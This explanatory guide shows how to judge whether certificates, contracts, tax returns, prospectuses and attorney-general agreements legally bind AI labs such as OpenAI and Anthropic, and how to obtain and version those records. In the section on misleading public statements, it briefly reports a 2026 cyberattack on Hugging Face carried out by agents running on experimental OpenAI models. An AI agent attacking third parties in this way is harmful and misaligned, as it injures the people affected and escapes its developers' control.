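# Corporate, charity and attorney-general records as evidence of what AI labs are obliged to do

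## What these records are and how to tell whether they bind a lab

Companies that build advanced AI have made many public commitments about safety and about benefiting humanity. Some appear in blog posts and mission statements, and others in documents that a court would enforce, such as certificates of incorporation, contracts and agreements with state officials. Still others appear in tax returns and securities filings, which look official but are mostly descriptive. The wording is often not enough to tell them apart, since "we will put safety first" can express a hope in one document and a duty in another. Whether a company has to keep a commitment depends on what kind of document it appears in, who made the commitment, and who could go to court over it.

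OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, are incorporated in Delaware, like most large US companies. Most of the rules that matter therefore come from Delaware company law.

### The legal entities and the people who run them

A corporation is a legal person, separate from the people who own or manage it. It can hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. Its founders create it by filing a certificate of incorporation ("the certificate") with a state. The certificate sets the corporation's purpose and, if it has shares, their classes and voting rights. A board of directors oversees the corporation and chooses its chief executive.

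In an ordinary for-profit corporation, the stockholders elect the directors and share in the profits. Directors owe a fiduciary duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide, and a fiduciary duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. Lawyers disagree about how far directors may favour the public at the stockholders' expense. Anthropic took no side when it announced its own governance structure in 2023, but it observed that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, which pushes directors toward the stockholders' financial interests. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, gave Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter as an example. In his view, even if the directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police a public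 forum, they would have breached their duties by refusing an offer so far above their advisers' valuation.

A nonprofit corporation has directors but no stockholders. It may earn money and own a profitable business, but it has to use what it has for the purpose in its certificate, and its directors owe their duties to that purpose. This mattered in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, reportedly told Helen Toner, one of the directors, that she had violated her duties by voting for the dismissal. *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, published by Obsolete, points out that under the nonprofit structure Toner owed her duty to humanity at large. A vote could therefore be proper even if it cost investors money.

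US law makes the state attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, mainly responsible for protecting the public's interest in charities. The Delaware Department of Justice, in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), described the attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had won concessions to ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose.

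A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit corporation that can pay its stockholders. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Unlike a charity, a PBC does not hold its assets for the public, and the attorney general does not act on behalf of its beneficiaries.

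The remaining entity is the purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust serves an aim instead and may have no individual beneficiary who can sue, so a reader has to check the trust's terms to see who, if anyone, can enforce them.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in outline

OpenAI's founders incorporated it as a Delaware nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., in 2015. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, benefits all of humanity. In 2018 it published the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles on its website that is not part of its certificate of incorporation. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary because it needed billions of dollars for computing. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary, and investors' returns were capped.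 OpenAI later planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed it. On 28 October 2025 it completed what it calls its recapitalization, in which the for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC and the nonprofit was renamed OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC and can replace them at any time. At closing the Foundation held 26% of the equity, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing, as Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*.

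Anthropic began in 2021 as a PBC and has never had a nonprofit above it. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a purpose trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T stock, that lets it elect some of the directors and, over time, a majority. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Anthropic's outside lawyers presented the trust as an addition to the basic PBC form that would let the company bind itself to safety and still earn profits for investors. Anthropic did not publish the Trust Agreement, the contract behind the trust, until it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic was the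 first major AI lab to go public, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

### Five questions to ask of any sentence

With this much law in hand, a reader can test a commitment one sentence at a time:

1. Which legal entity carries the obligation?
2. What exactly must it do?
3. Toward whom does it owe this?
4. Who can enforce it in court?
5. Who can change it, and by what vote?

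A sentence is unlikely to work as a legal obligation, however solemn its tone, if nobody has to act, no definite act is required, or nobody can sue. Whether the promise can be changed is a separate question, because a promise that is fully binding today can be removed by a single vote.

Company names make it easy to mistake which legal entity has made a promise. In a post announcing its for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI (2019) said it would use "OpenAI" to mean the subsidiary, OpenAI LP. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), "OpenAI" means the nonprofit and its subsidiaries, but the only parties to the agreement are the attorney general and the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc. A contract ordinarily binds only its parties, so a reader has to ask how a promise by the parent binds the company that builds the models. California's 2026 lawsuit over OpenAI's security practices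 named OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as separate defendants. Pledges by individuals can also be mistaken for company obligations. ABC News reported that Anthropic promised at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund, and that its founders promised to give away 80% of what they own. The seven founders made the second pledge themselves, so nobody could hold the company to it.

What an entity must do depends on the verb in each commitment. The Delaware Department of Justice listed several kinds of commitments that it obtained from OpenAI in 2025. The attorney general is to receive advance notice of significant governance changes, which is a definite act. Directors of OpenAI Group PBC must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. This governs how they reason, so an outsider would struggle to prove a breach. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee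 of the Foundation's board, has authority to halt the release of a model. This power may be very important, but the press release contains no rule about when the committee must use it.

An entity often owes a duty to someone other than the person who stands to gain from it. A PBC's certificate may name humanity as the beneficiary, but under the Delaware Code that provision does not give its directors a duty to any member of the public. They owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders. Under a contract, a party normally owes its duty only to the other party.

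Enforcement depends on standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. A stockholder with a large enough holding can sue over a PBC's failure to balance interests, a party can sue on its contract, and an attorney general can act for a charity's beneficiaries. Most people who care how an AI lab behaves fall into none of these groups. *An Open Letter*, from the Not For Private Gain campaign, argued that OpenAI's founders had given it a legally enforceable duty to favour the public over investors. The letter was addressed to the two attorneys general, which made sense because members of the public can rarely sue to enforce such a duty. Musk, who had sat on the nonprofit's board until 2018, did sue over OpenAI's move away from its original form. A jury rejected his $150 billion suit in May 2026, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

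The cap on OpenAI investors' returns shows why the power to change a promise matters. In 2019 the company capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor, so it was more than an aspiration. But OpenAI also warned in the post describing the cap that it might update its arrangements "as the world changes", and since October 2025 every holder has owned conventional stock with no cap on its gains. As far as the public record shows, the people with the power to replace the cap did so without breaking the promise.

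Anthropic built a similar exit into its trust and disclosed it at the start. The trustees can agree on changes with either the board or the other stockholders. Anthropic also described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic's reason, a fair one, was that the trust is an experiment and experiments like this rarely go right at the first attempt. Because stockholders have this power, anyone judging how firmly the trust binds Anthropic needs to know the required percentages and who holds the votes.

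### Words that weaken a promise

Lawyers seldom write an absolute promise when a qualified one will do. The qualifications are easy to skim past, and they do different things.

Phrases such as "reasonably promptly" and "reasonable efforts" replace a fixed result with a standard that a judge would apply afterwards. The promise still binds, but a breach is harder to prove. "Subject to fiduciary duties" usually weakens a promise more. It allows directors to set the promise aside if they conclude that keeping it would breach their duties, and they are the first to judge whether it would. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have considerable discretion in making that judgment, because their duty is to balance several interests.

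"Intends to", "aspires to" and "strives to" describe a state of mind. The statement "we intend to publish our test results" is true if the intention was real when it was written, even if no results ever appear. "Generally" means that there are exceptions, often set out in another document.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, uses several qualifying phrases on its cover pages. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) "to help ensure" that management balances the company's goals responsibly. The trust "is intended to operate" as an independent body, and it "generally has the authority" to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. None of this suggests bad faith, since a summary has to leave things out. But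 "generally" suggests there are exceptions, and a careful reader would look for them in the certificate and the Trust Agreement.

Other sentences on the same pages are unhedged. Delaware law requires the company, like every PBC, to balance the three sets of interests. A company owned by the founders will hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of all directors except the Class T directors. Exact figures like this tend to come from a document with legal force, and a reader can usually trace them to it.

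### "Don't be evil"

Google's best-known promise, "Don't be evil", fails the test almost completely, although it appears in about as official a document as a company can produce. Google filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2004) on 29 April 2004 for its first sale of shares to the public. In a letter near the front, under the heading "Don't be evil", the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, wrote that a company that does good things for the world would serve its shareholders better in the long term, even if it gave up some short-term gains. They called this "an important aspect of our culture".

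Google's *Founders' IPO Letter* leaves unclear who is bound by the motto "Don't be evil". Page and Brin signed the letter and wrote as "we", sometimes meaning themselves and sometimes the company. The motto forbids no particular act, and the sentences after it express a belief and describe a culture. The founders wrote much about users and the world, but when they turned to legal duty, they wrote of their duty "as fiduciaries for our shareholders". Nothing in the letter gives users a right to sue. It also contains no procedure for amending the motto, which Google could drop without a vote. ABC News noted that the words were not legally binding, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, still hosts a copy of the letter on its website, but this does not change the letter's legal effect.

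The prospectus summary contains a harder case a few pages later. Google listed "key commitments we have made to our users", among them that it would not accept payment for the inclusion or ranking of search results. The company is clearly the speaker, and the act is definite enough to check. But the word "commitment" adds no legal force. The sentence gives users no vote and no claim of their own, and Google kept as much freedom to revise this policy as any other. By contrast, the founders hedged twice in one sentence, saying they "intend to contribute" about 1% of the company's equity and profits "in some form" to a foundation.

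The same filing also describes voting rights that did bind the company. Each Class B share, the kind the founders held, would carry ten votes, while each Class A share sold to the public would carry one. Page and Brin explained that this would leave them with significant control over the company's decisions. Although the prospectus only told investors about these voting rights, a stockholder could enforce them in court because rights of this kind come from a corporation's certificate.

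### Records that create a duty and records that describe one

A certificate creates rights and duties when the state accepts it for filing, and a contract does so when the parties agree to it. A tax return, press release or prospectus ordinarily just describes rights and duties that were created elsewhere, if they exist at all. These descriptions are still useful evidence. For example, Form 990, the annual return that a tax-exempt nonprofit files with the Internal Revenue Service, can show whom the nonprofit paid and how it described its mission that year, although the description does not oblige it to keep that mission. There is less of this evidence for companies without a charity in their structure. Willison (2026), comparing OpenAI's mission statements with Anthropic's, noted that a PBC, unlike a nonprofit, does not have to file public documents with the tax authority every year.

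In its 2019 announcement, for example, OpenAI wrote that its obligation to the OpenAI Charter came first, even at the expense of investors' financial stake, and that every investor and employee signed an agreement to that effect. Those agreements, not the announcement, made the duty binding. Not For Private Gain later quoted the for-profit's operating agreement, which says the duty to the mission and the OpenAI Charter's principles takes "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". In the same letter, the group complained that OpenAI had not said whether the directors of the proposed PBC would owe any such primary duty. Someone who read only the announcement could have missed why that omission mattered, since the mission statement on the website remained the same.

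Companies can also describe the same rule differently. OpenAI says on its website that a PBC has to advance its stated mission and consider all stakeholders. In 2023 Anthropic described the form more modestly, saying it gives directors "legal latitude" to weigh the public interest without making them directly accountable to the public. The statute requires directors to balance interests, which is weaker than a duty to advance the mission but stronger than permission. Anthropic's description is arguably the better guide to practice, because so few people can sue, but neither company's paraphrase can replace the statute's text.

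A document's title doesn't settle whether it binds a lab either. Business people often use "memorandum of understanding" (MOU) for a statement of plans that either side can abandon. In September 2025 OpenAI referred to its "non-binding MOU with Microsoft". The following month it made a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General, whose opening words describe it as a record of the parties' agreement. Whether a particular memorandum binds depends on its terms, which the reader has to test with the five questions.

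A company can be sued over a false public statement even if the statement did not oblige it to do anything. Investors can sue over material misstatements in a registration statement, and states can act against companies that mislead the public. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based partly on a claim that OpenAI misled the public. It followed a July 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents running on experimental OpenAI models. The state alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely, and that it broke its own internal policies. The claim about misleading statements does not depend on OpenAI having made a promise to anyone. If the state proves its case, a court could order OpenAI to change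 how it tests models, and the company would be legally bound by that order, though it was not bound by its assurances.

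## Finding the records and the version in force

The five questions give a useful answer only if the reader has the right text: the document itself, from the right company, with nothing later replacing it. The work goes most smoothly in this order:

1. Find the company's exact legal name and the state that registered it.
2. Get that state's list of everything the company has filed.
3. Order the certificate and its amendments.
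4. Collect the records that other offices hold.
5. Enter each document on an entity chart and in a version history before quoting it.

The table gives costs as of December 2026.

| Record | Who files or issues it | Who holds it | How to get it | Cost and delay | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware certificates and amendments | The corporation | Delaware Division of Corporations | Online request service, or post | $10 for the first page, $2 for each further page; perhaps one to three weeks | Bylaws, stockholder agreements, trust agreements |
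| Nevada articles of incorporation and amendments | The corporation | Nevada Secretary of State | Free online search, then a copy order | $2 a page, plus $30 to certify; up to about 15 days for certified copies | Bylaws, stockholder agreements |
| Form 990 | The nonprofit, every year | IRS; ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer | Download | Free; often a year or more behind | Most donors' names |
| Form 1023, the application for tax exemption | The nonprofit, once | IRS; the nonprofit itself | Written request | Free or a copying charge; the nonprofit has 30 days to answer | Trade secrets, if the IRS agrees to withhold them |
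| California charity registration and renewals | Charities operating or holding assets in California | Registry of Charities and Fundraisers | Online search | Free; as prompt as the charity's own filing | Donors' names |
| Agreements with attorneys general | The attorney general | The office's press pages | Download | Free; usually on the day of the announcement | Working papers, and sometimes the agreement itself |
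| Registration statements, prospectuses and exhibits | The company | The SEC's EDGAR database | Download | Free; usually within a day of public filing | Confidential drafts, redacted contract terms |

### Ordering from Delaware and Nevada

Under the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Fee Schedule* (2026), a plain copy of a 24-page certificate costs $56 and a certified copy costs $98 ($50 plus $2 a page). A certified copy carries the state's confirmation that it matches the original, but a plain copy is enough for most research. Older guides may give other prices because a law signed in May 2026 raised many of the Division's fees from 1 August, according to Shumaker's *How Delaware's New Fee and Tax Increases May Affect Your Business Entities* (2026).

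Checking which documents a company has filed before ordering copies is worthwhile. The Delaware Division of Corporations offers an online status report with the current filing history for $20, and a certificate listing every document the company has filed, with dates, for $175 (*Accessing Corporate Information*). Staff no longer give out filing histories by telephone or live chat.

The postal order form in the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Instructions for properly completing a Certification Memo* has boxes for "All Charter Documents", for "Restated forward" and for documents filed on a particular date. "Charter" here means the certificate and its amendments. A restated certificate puts the whole text in one document, so "Restated forward" should include the latest restatement and any charter documents filed after it. That is enough to learn the current rule, but a reader who wants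 to see how the rule has changed needs "All Charter Documents".

The Delaware Division of Corporations replies by post or courier, not by fax or email. It promises no standard processing time and warns of longer waits than normal. The figure in the table is only a rough guide to copy orders, because it comes from an estimate of one to three weeks for certificates of good standing by Bizee, a company that sells incorporation services. Next-day handling of a plain copy costs an extra $20, and same-day handling $40. *Amounts payable to Secretary of State upon filing certificate or other paper*, a section of the Delaware Code, requires payment for these records and limits them to photocopies or images, even if someone requests them under the state's Freedom of Information Act.

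Nevada's records are cheaper to browse. The Nevada Secretary of State's *Commercial Recordings* points to a free search that shows a company's status and officers, and the state's SilverFlume portal displays filing histories. State law sets the price of copies at $2 a page. *Nevada Certified Copy Of Articles Of Organization Or Incorporation*, a guide from the filing service Northwest Registered Agent, lists a further $30 for certification and a normal wait of up to 15 days plus mailing time. Searching by brand name can miss a company. For example, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, appears in SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023) as X.AI Corp.

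### Tax, charity and securities records

The IRS posts Form 990s on its website, and ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, republishes them in its Nonprofit Explorer. Searching by employer identification number, the nine-digit number that the IRS assigns, avoids confusion between similar names. The returns appear late, because a nonprofit whose year ends in December has until mid-May to file and can extend that to mid-November, and publication takes more time. But each return must describe the nonprofit's mission, as Willison pointed out, so successive returns show any changes to that description.

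An organization files Form 1023 only once, when it asks the IRS to recognize it as tax-exempt. It must give a copy to anyone who asks, along with its three most recent returns. OpenAI applied on 1 September 2016 and had its exemption letter by 3 November. That year it told the IRS that regularly sharing its research with the public was "central to the mission", according to the Associated Press article *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

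California's charity register may have papers that a researcher would otherwise have to buy or could not get. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) comes with the nonprofit's 2015 certificate, which Delaware would charge for, and its bylaws, which Delaware does not hold. California also told registrants to attach any amendments, the Form 1023 and the IRS's exemption letter. But the register can lag badly. Charities had to register within 30 days of first receiving assets. OpenAI gave that date as 7 January 2016, and the attorney general's office stamped its form on 28 August 2017, nearly 20 months later. An empty search result is therefore weak evidence that a charity has no duties in California.

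EDGAR is free and needs no account. It holds what a company has filed publicly, but a company preparing to sell shares may first submit a draft for the SEC to review in private. OpenAI submitted such a draft in June 2026, so a search that month would not have found it. The exhibits often matter more than the prospectus because they include the full text of the certificate and major contracts, except for contract terms the company has blacked out, which are usually marked.

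### A worked example: Anthropic's certificate in 2024

Anthropic had not said how large a majority of stockholders it would take to change its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) without the trustees' consent. To find out, Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the blog AI Lab Watch, obtained the company's certificate of incorporation and its past versions from Delaware on 11 June 2024. He reported this the next day in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (Stein-Perlman, 2024). The equivalent request on the Delaware Division of Corporations' postal form is "All Charter Documents".

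The certificate contained the voting thresholds. The Trust Agreement was not among the papers, because companies do not have to file that kind of contract with the Division. Stein-Perlman later asked Anthropic to publish the agreement, or at least let an outsider he trusted read it.

Stein-Perlman published his results in a post and put the documents themselves in a Google Drive folder. In the post he quoted the voting clause at length, gave article and page numbers, marked what was already public, and admitted that he lacked the background to spot a well-hidden loophole. The folder was more valuable because readers can use it to correct mistakes in the post, such as numbering the article on amendments IX in one place and XI in another. Willison came across the folder in February 2026, after asking Anthropic's AI model Claude about the company's mission statements, and could see that the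 public benefit named in the 2021 certificate had later changed. The documents he compared ran only to 2024, so anyone who wants the text in force today has to go back to Delaware or EDGAR.

### Drawing an entity chart

An entity chart has one box for each legal entity, listing its exact name, any former names, its state and registration number, and the documents that bind it. Ownership and the power to appoint directors need separate lines because the two can differ. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, is a minority owner of OpenAI Group PBC but appoints its whole board. Registration numbers help because a corporation can change its name and remain the same legal person. OpenAI, Inc.'s Delaware file number is 5902936, and its employer identification number is 81-0861541.

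A simple version for OpenAI can take the form of a table.

| Entity | Period | Who controls it | Main binding documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc., now OpenAI Foundation | Since 2015 | Its own board | Its certificate and bylaws; the memorandum of understanding (MOU) with California |
| The for-profit subsidiary | 2019 to October 2025 | The nonprofit | Its operating agreement; contracts with investors |
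| OpenAI Group PBC | Since October 2025 | OpenAI Foundation | Its own certificate and bylaws |

The middle row is too simple. In 2019 OpenAI called its new subsidiary OpenAI LP (a limited partnership). OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's attorney general in May 2025 and described a "for-profit LLC" (a limited liability company) that had been under the nonprofit since 2019. These legal forms have different governing documents, so a full chart needs a row for every registered name and the date of each change.

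The dates matter because a duty does not automatically pass from one entity to its successor. The primary duty to the mission that Not For Private Gain discusses was in the LLC's operating agreement, so the new PBC's certificate would have had to restate it for it to continue. The copy of the MOU posted by the California Attorney General records several provisions to look for in the PBC's certificate, including the mission-only rule for safety and security decisions. A reader who wants to rely on that rule against OpenAI Group PBC should order the certificate itself.

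When someone has quoted the wrong entity, the signature block or the definitions usually give it away.

### Keeping a version history

A version history lists each filing's type, the date the state received it, the date it took effect, what it changed and where to find a copy. The two dates can differ because a company may file a document that takes effect later. The text in force on any day is the latest restated certificate in effect, plus any later amendments that had taken effect by then. The history also needs to include mergers and conversions, since either can alter or replace a certificate.

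xAI shows how an out-of-date version can mislead. A printout of its Nevada filing history from 14 April 2023 lists two documents, both filed on 9 March: articles of incorporation for an ordinary for-profit company and an initial list of officers. According to Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), xAI amended its articles that April to become a benefit corporation, Nevada's counterpart to a PBC, and dropped the status in May 2024. Even so, it was still describing itself to a court as a Nevada benefit corporation in May 2025. Someone who relied on the printout would have missed both changes, and someone who relied on the court papers would have missed the second. A fresh filing history would have revealed the problem, because it would have shown a later amendment than the one the reader had.

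Securities filings go out of date faster. The prospectus in a first registration statement is preliminary. It normally carries a notice that it is subject to completion, leaves the price blank, and may attach a "form of" certificate that the company plans to adopt when the sale closes. Amended versions appear on EDGAR as S-1/A. The final prospectus usually appears under a code beginning 424B, and the certificate as adopted often appears as an exhibit to a later report. Anthropic's registration statement came more than three weeks before its shares began trading, and it said the founders' special voting share "will" exist. To say that the share exists, a writer should cite the final prospectus or the certificate that took effect.

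### Testing a press release against the certificate

California's attorney general posted its signed MOU, which has numbered terms, but the Delaware Department of Justice announced its Statement of No Objection in a press release that lists the main conditions in the office's own words. Such a summary usually has no signature, definitions or clause numbers, and its author chose what to leave out.

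A sentence in Delaware's release of 28 October 2025 reads as though OpenAI, Inc. was incorporated in 2015 with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The certificate Delaware received on 8 December 2015 does not mention AGI. It states that OpenAI's specific purpose is to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to" artificial intelligence, and says the technology will benefit the public. OpenAI also did not mention AGI when it described its main activity to California in 2017.

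The release may have attached the present mission to the date of incorporation, and whoever wrote it had no particular reason to trace the wording's history. The release also refers to the nonprofit's "current mission", which leaves room for an earlier one. But anyone who cited the sentence as proof that OpenAI has had a legal duty concerning AGI since 2015 would be wrong, and would also miss the original certificate's statement that the company would seek to open-source its technology "when applicable". A reader needs the amendments that OpenAI filed after 2015 to find out when the AGI wording became binding.

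## What OpenAI's nonprofit certificate of incorporation requires

The certificate that created OpenAI's nonprofit in 2015 has eight short articles, mostly in standard wording for a US charity seeking tax exemption. Only two sentences concern AI technology. OpenAI rewrote both in April 2020, so the nonprofit's duties depend on the date in question.

OpenAI's 2017 registration papers include the full text of the original certificate of 8 December 2015. In a letter to the attorneys general, Not For Private Gain (2025) dated the amended certificate to 23 April 2020. OpenAI (2025) quoted the main changes in an October 2025 court brief. There should also be a later amendment, because a certificate states the corporation's legal name, and OpenAI announced that the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025. Anyone who needs the current wording can order it from Delaware.

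| Subject | December 2015 | April 2020 | Effect on the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific purpose | To fund the "research, development and distribution" of AI technology | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | Replaces an activity with a result; adds humanity as beneficiary |
| Technology | "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" | "will seek to distribute it for the public benefit when applicable" | Weakens the duty: other forms of distribution will do |

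### The purpose and the open-source sentence

The 2015 purpose was an activity, funding AI research, which an outsider could check from the nonprofit's spending. The 2020 purpose, which matches the mission in the OpenAI Charter, is a result that depends on technology not yet developed. It adds a constraint, because a plan to build AGI for the benefit of a few owners would plainly conflict with it, but compliance is harder to test. One board could race to build AGI before less careful rivals, another could refuse to build it at all, and both could claim to comply.

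The change to the technology sentence is easier to judge. Open sourcing software means publishing it under terms that let anyone use, study and change it. A company can distribute a product while keeping its workings secret, for example by selling access through a website. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), a letter of 15 May 2025 to California's attorney general, the company's lawyers cited more than 500 million ChatGPT users as evidence that it was spreading AI's benefits broadly. This is a reasonable answer to the 2020 sentence, which refers to distributing technology, but a poor one to the 2015 sentence, which refers to open sourcing it.

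OpenAI's practice began to change before its certificate did. In July 2019, while the 2015 certificate was still in force, the nonprofit and its for-profit subsidiary signed an agreement giving Microsoft the exclusive right to commercialize one of their models for a year, during which the model could not be open source, according to a January 2026 ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw). The agreement does not prove a breach, because the nonprofit only had to "seek" to open source its technology "when applicable", and its directors could have argued that a year's delay would pay for more research. After the certificate changed in April 2020, they no longer needed that argument for new technology.

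### Private gain, dedication and dissolution

Article THIRD also states that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person". Not For Private Gain took its name from this sentence and was still quoting it in 2025. Article FIFTH irrevocably dedicates the corporation's property to the purposes in Article THIRD. It also forbids any part of the income or assets to "inure to the benefit" of a director, officer, member or other private person, which means nobody may take a share of the charity's money as an owner would.

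People may still be paid for their work. The bylaws OpenAI adopted in January 2016 allow directors a reasonable fee and require the board to find executives' pay "just and reasonable". OpenAI also argues that others may profit from work the nonprofit supports. According to the OpenAI letter, employees and investors received stakes in the for-profit subsidiary to attract the talent and money the mission needed, and this did not improperly take anything from the charity. The lawyers compared OpenAI to the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that controls the company behind the Firefox browser. The comparison shows that the structure is lawful in principle, but not that the terms of any particular deal were fair to the charity.

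If the corporation dissolves, Article FIFTH requires any assets left after paying its debts to go to another tax-exempt nonprofit or to a government for a public purpose. The directors could not divide these assets among themselves or give them to investors. The recipient would not have to work on AI or share OpenAI's purpose. A religious charity, for example, would qualify.

Article FOURTH contains the firmest language in the document. The corporation "shall not" take part in political campaigns or carry on activities forbidden to a tax-exempt charity, whereas it promises only to "seek" to open source technology. OpenAI's brief compares only the wording on purpose and technology, so a reader who wants to rely on Articles FOURTH or FIFTH today would need to check whether the later versions changed them.

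### Who can amend the certificate

The 2015 certificate has no clause on its own amendment, which leaves the matter to Delaware company law and the bylaws. The OpenAI bylaws make the directors the corporation's members as well, give the members a vote on any amendment, and stop board committees from adopting one themselves. (Article SEVENTH of the certificate says that the corporation has no members. A certificate prevails over bylaws, but here the same people vote either way.)

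Very few people therefore had to agree to a change. In August 2017 the registration form listed three directors, Chris Clark, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, so any two of them were a majority. Being a donor or employee did not give anyone a vote. Neither the certificate nor the bylaws required an attorney general's consent, although in 2025 OpenAI promised the attorneys general that it would keep the mission unchanged.

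### What the purpose requires of directors

A charitable purpose clause mainly limits what directors may do. They may take any lawful action that furthers the purpose, but they may not spend the charity's money on anything else, however worthwhile. Lawyers call an act outside a corporation's powers "ultra vires". Not For Private Gain applied the term to OpenAI's plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business, arguing that the plan would be contrary to the certificate. Enforcement falls mainly to the state. A California statute, cited in the Attorney General's 2025 memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, gives that office primary responsibility for ensuring that charities comply with their articles of incorporation, California's term for a certificate.

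Within that limit, directors have wide discretion. Under the bylaws, the board normally keeps "complete control and discretion" over contributions. It can withdraw its approval of a grant and use the money for any other purpose the certificate allows, unless a charitable trust or contract restricts its use.

The decision to set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 shows how broad this discretion can be. According to the OpenAI letter, the board had concluded that donations could never pay for the computing OpenAI needed. The letter says GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. A judge reviewing such a decision would normally ask whether the directors had informed themselves and acted loyally for the charitable purpose, not whether another plan would have served that purpose better.

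Legal experts told Obsolete that, for a change as large as its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI should have had to prove that the change would advance the mission. The attorneys general have also read a specific duty into the nonprofit's general purpose. In a September 2025 letter that Obsolete quoted, they told the board that ensuring AI's safe deployment "is mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that they would enforce this. Their reading matters because they can go to court over it, but it is not a judge's ruling.

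### Whether earlier gifts stay bound to the original purpose

OpenAI received about $133 million in donations between 2016 and 2020, and the 2015 certificate was in force for most of that time. If the directors could change the purpose in 2020, did the new purpose also apply to donations already made?

The argument that amending the purpose did not release earlier gifts starts with the word "irrevocably" in Article FIFTH. A dedication would mean little if the directors could undo it by rewriting the purpose. On this view, an amendment governs later gifts, while money given earlier, and whatever it paid for, stays tied to the 2015 purposes. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations relied on a related principle when it petitioned California's attorney general on 9 April 2025. In the petition, as quoted in the OpenAI letter, the group claimed that a charitable trust covered "all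 of OpenAI, Inc.'s assets" and that OpenAI had failed to protect them. *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles* (1953) supports the critics, because California's supreme court treated all the assets of a purely charitable corporation as held in trust for the purposes declared in its articles.

Article FIFTH can also be read more loosely. It dedicates the property to the purposes in another article of the certificate, and a lawyer could take this to mean whatever purposes that article lists at the time. The assets would then have to stay charitable, but the charitable purpose could change. The 2015 certificate does not settle which reading is correct.

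In its letter of May 2025, OpenAI avoided the question by accepting, for the sake of argument, that all the nonprofit's assets were in a charitable trust. It denied that anyone had diverted them. OpenAI said that by 2025 those assets were mainly shares in the for-profit business. The nonprofit had transferred its earlier assets to the business in 2019 in exchange for a capped stake worth their fair market value, according to an independent valuation that the board had requested. It also kept a residual stake, a right to profits above the investors' caps. The petitioners did not claim that these stakes had gone to private uses, so in OpenAI's view no assets had been diverted. OpenAI contrasted this with *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967), in which a nonprofit had allegedly given trust assets to its own members for nothing.

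This is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI gave away the charity's wealth if the valuation was sound, but the letter does not give the valuer's conclusion. Any payout from the residual stake was also a long way off. According to the order published by FindLaw, an OpenAI representative testified that profits had to pass a cap of more than $250 billion before any residual returns reached the nonprofit.

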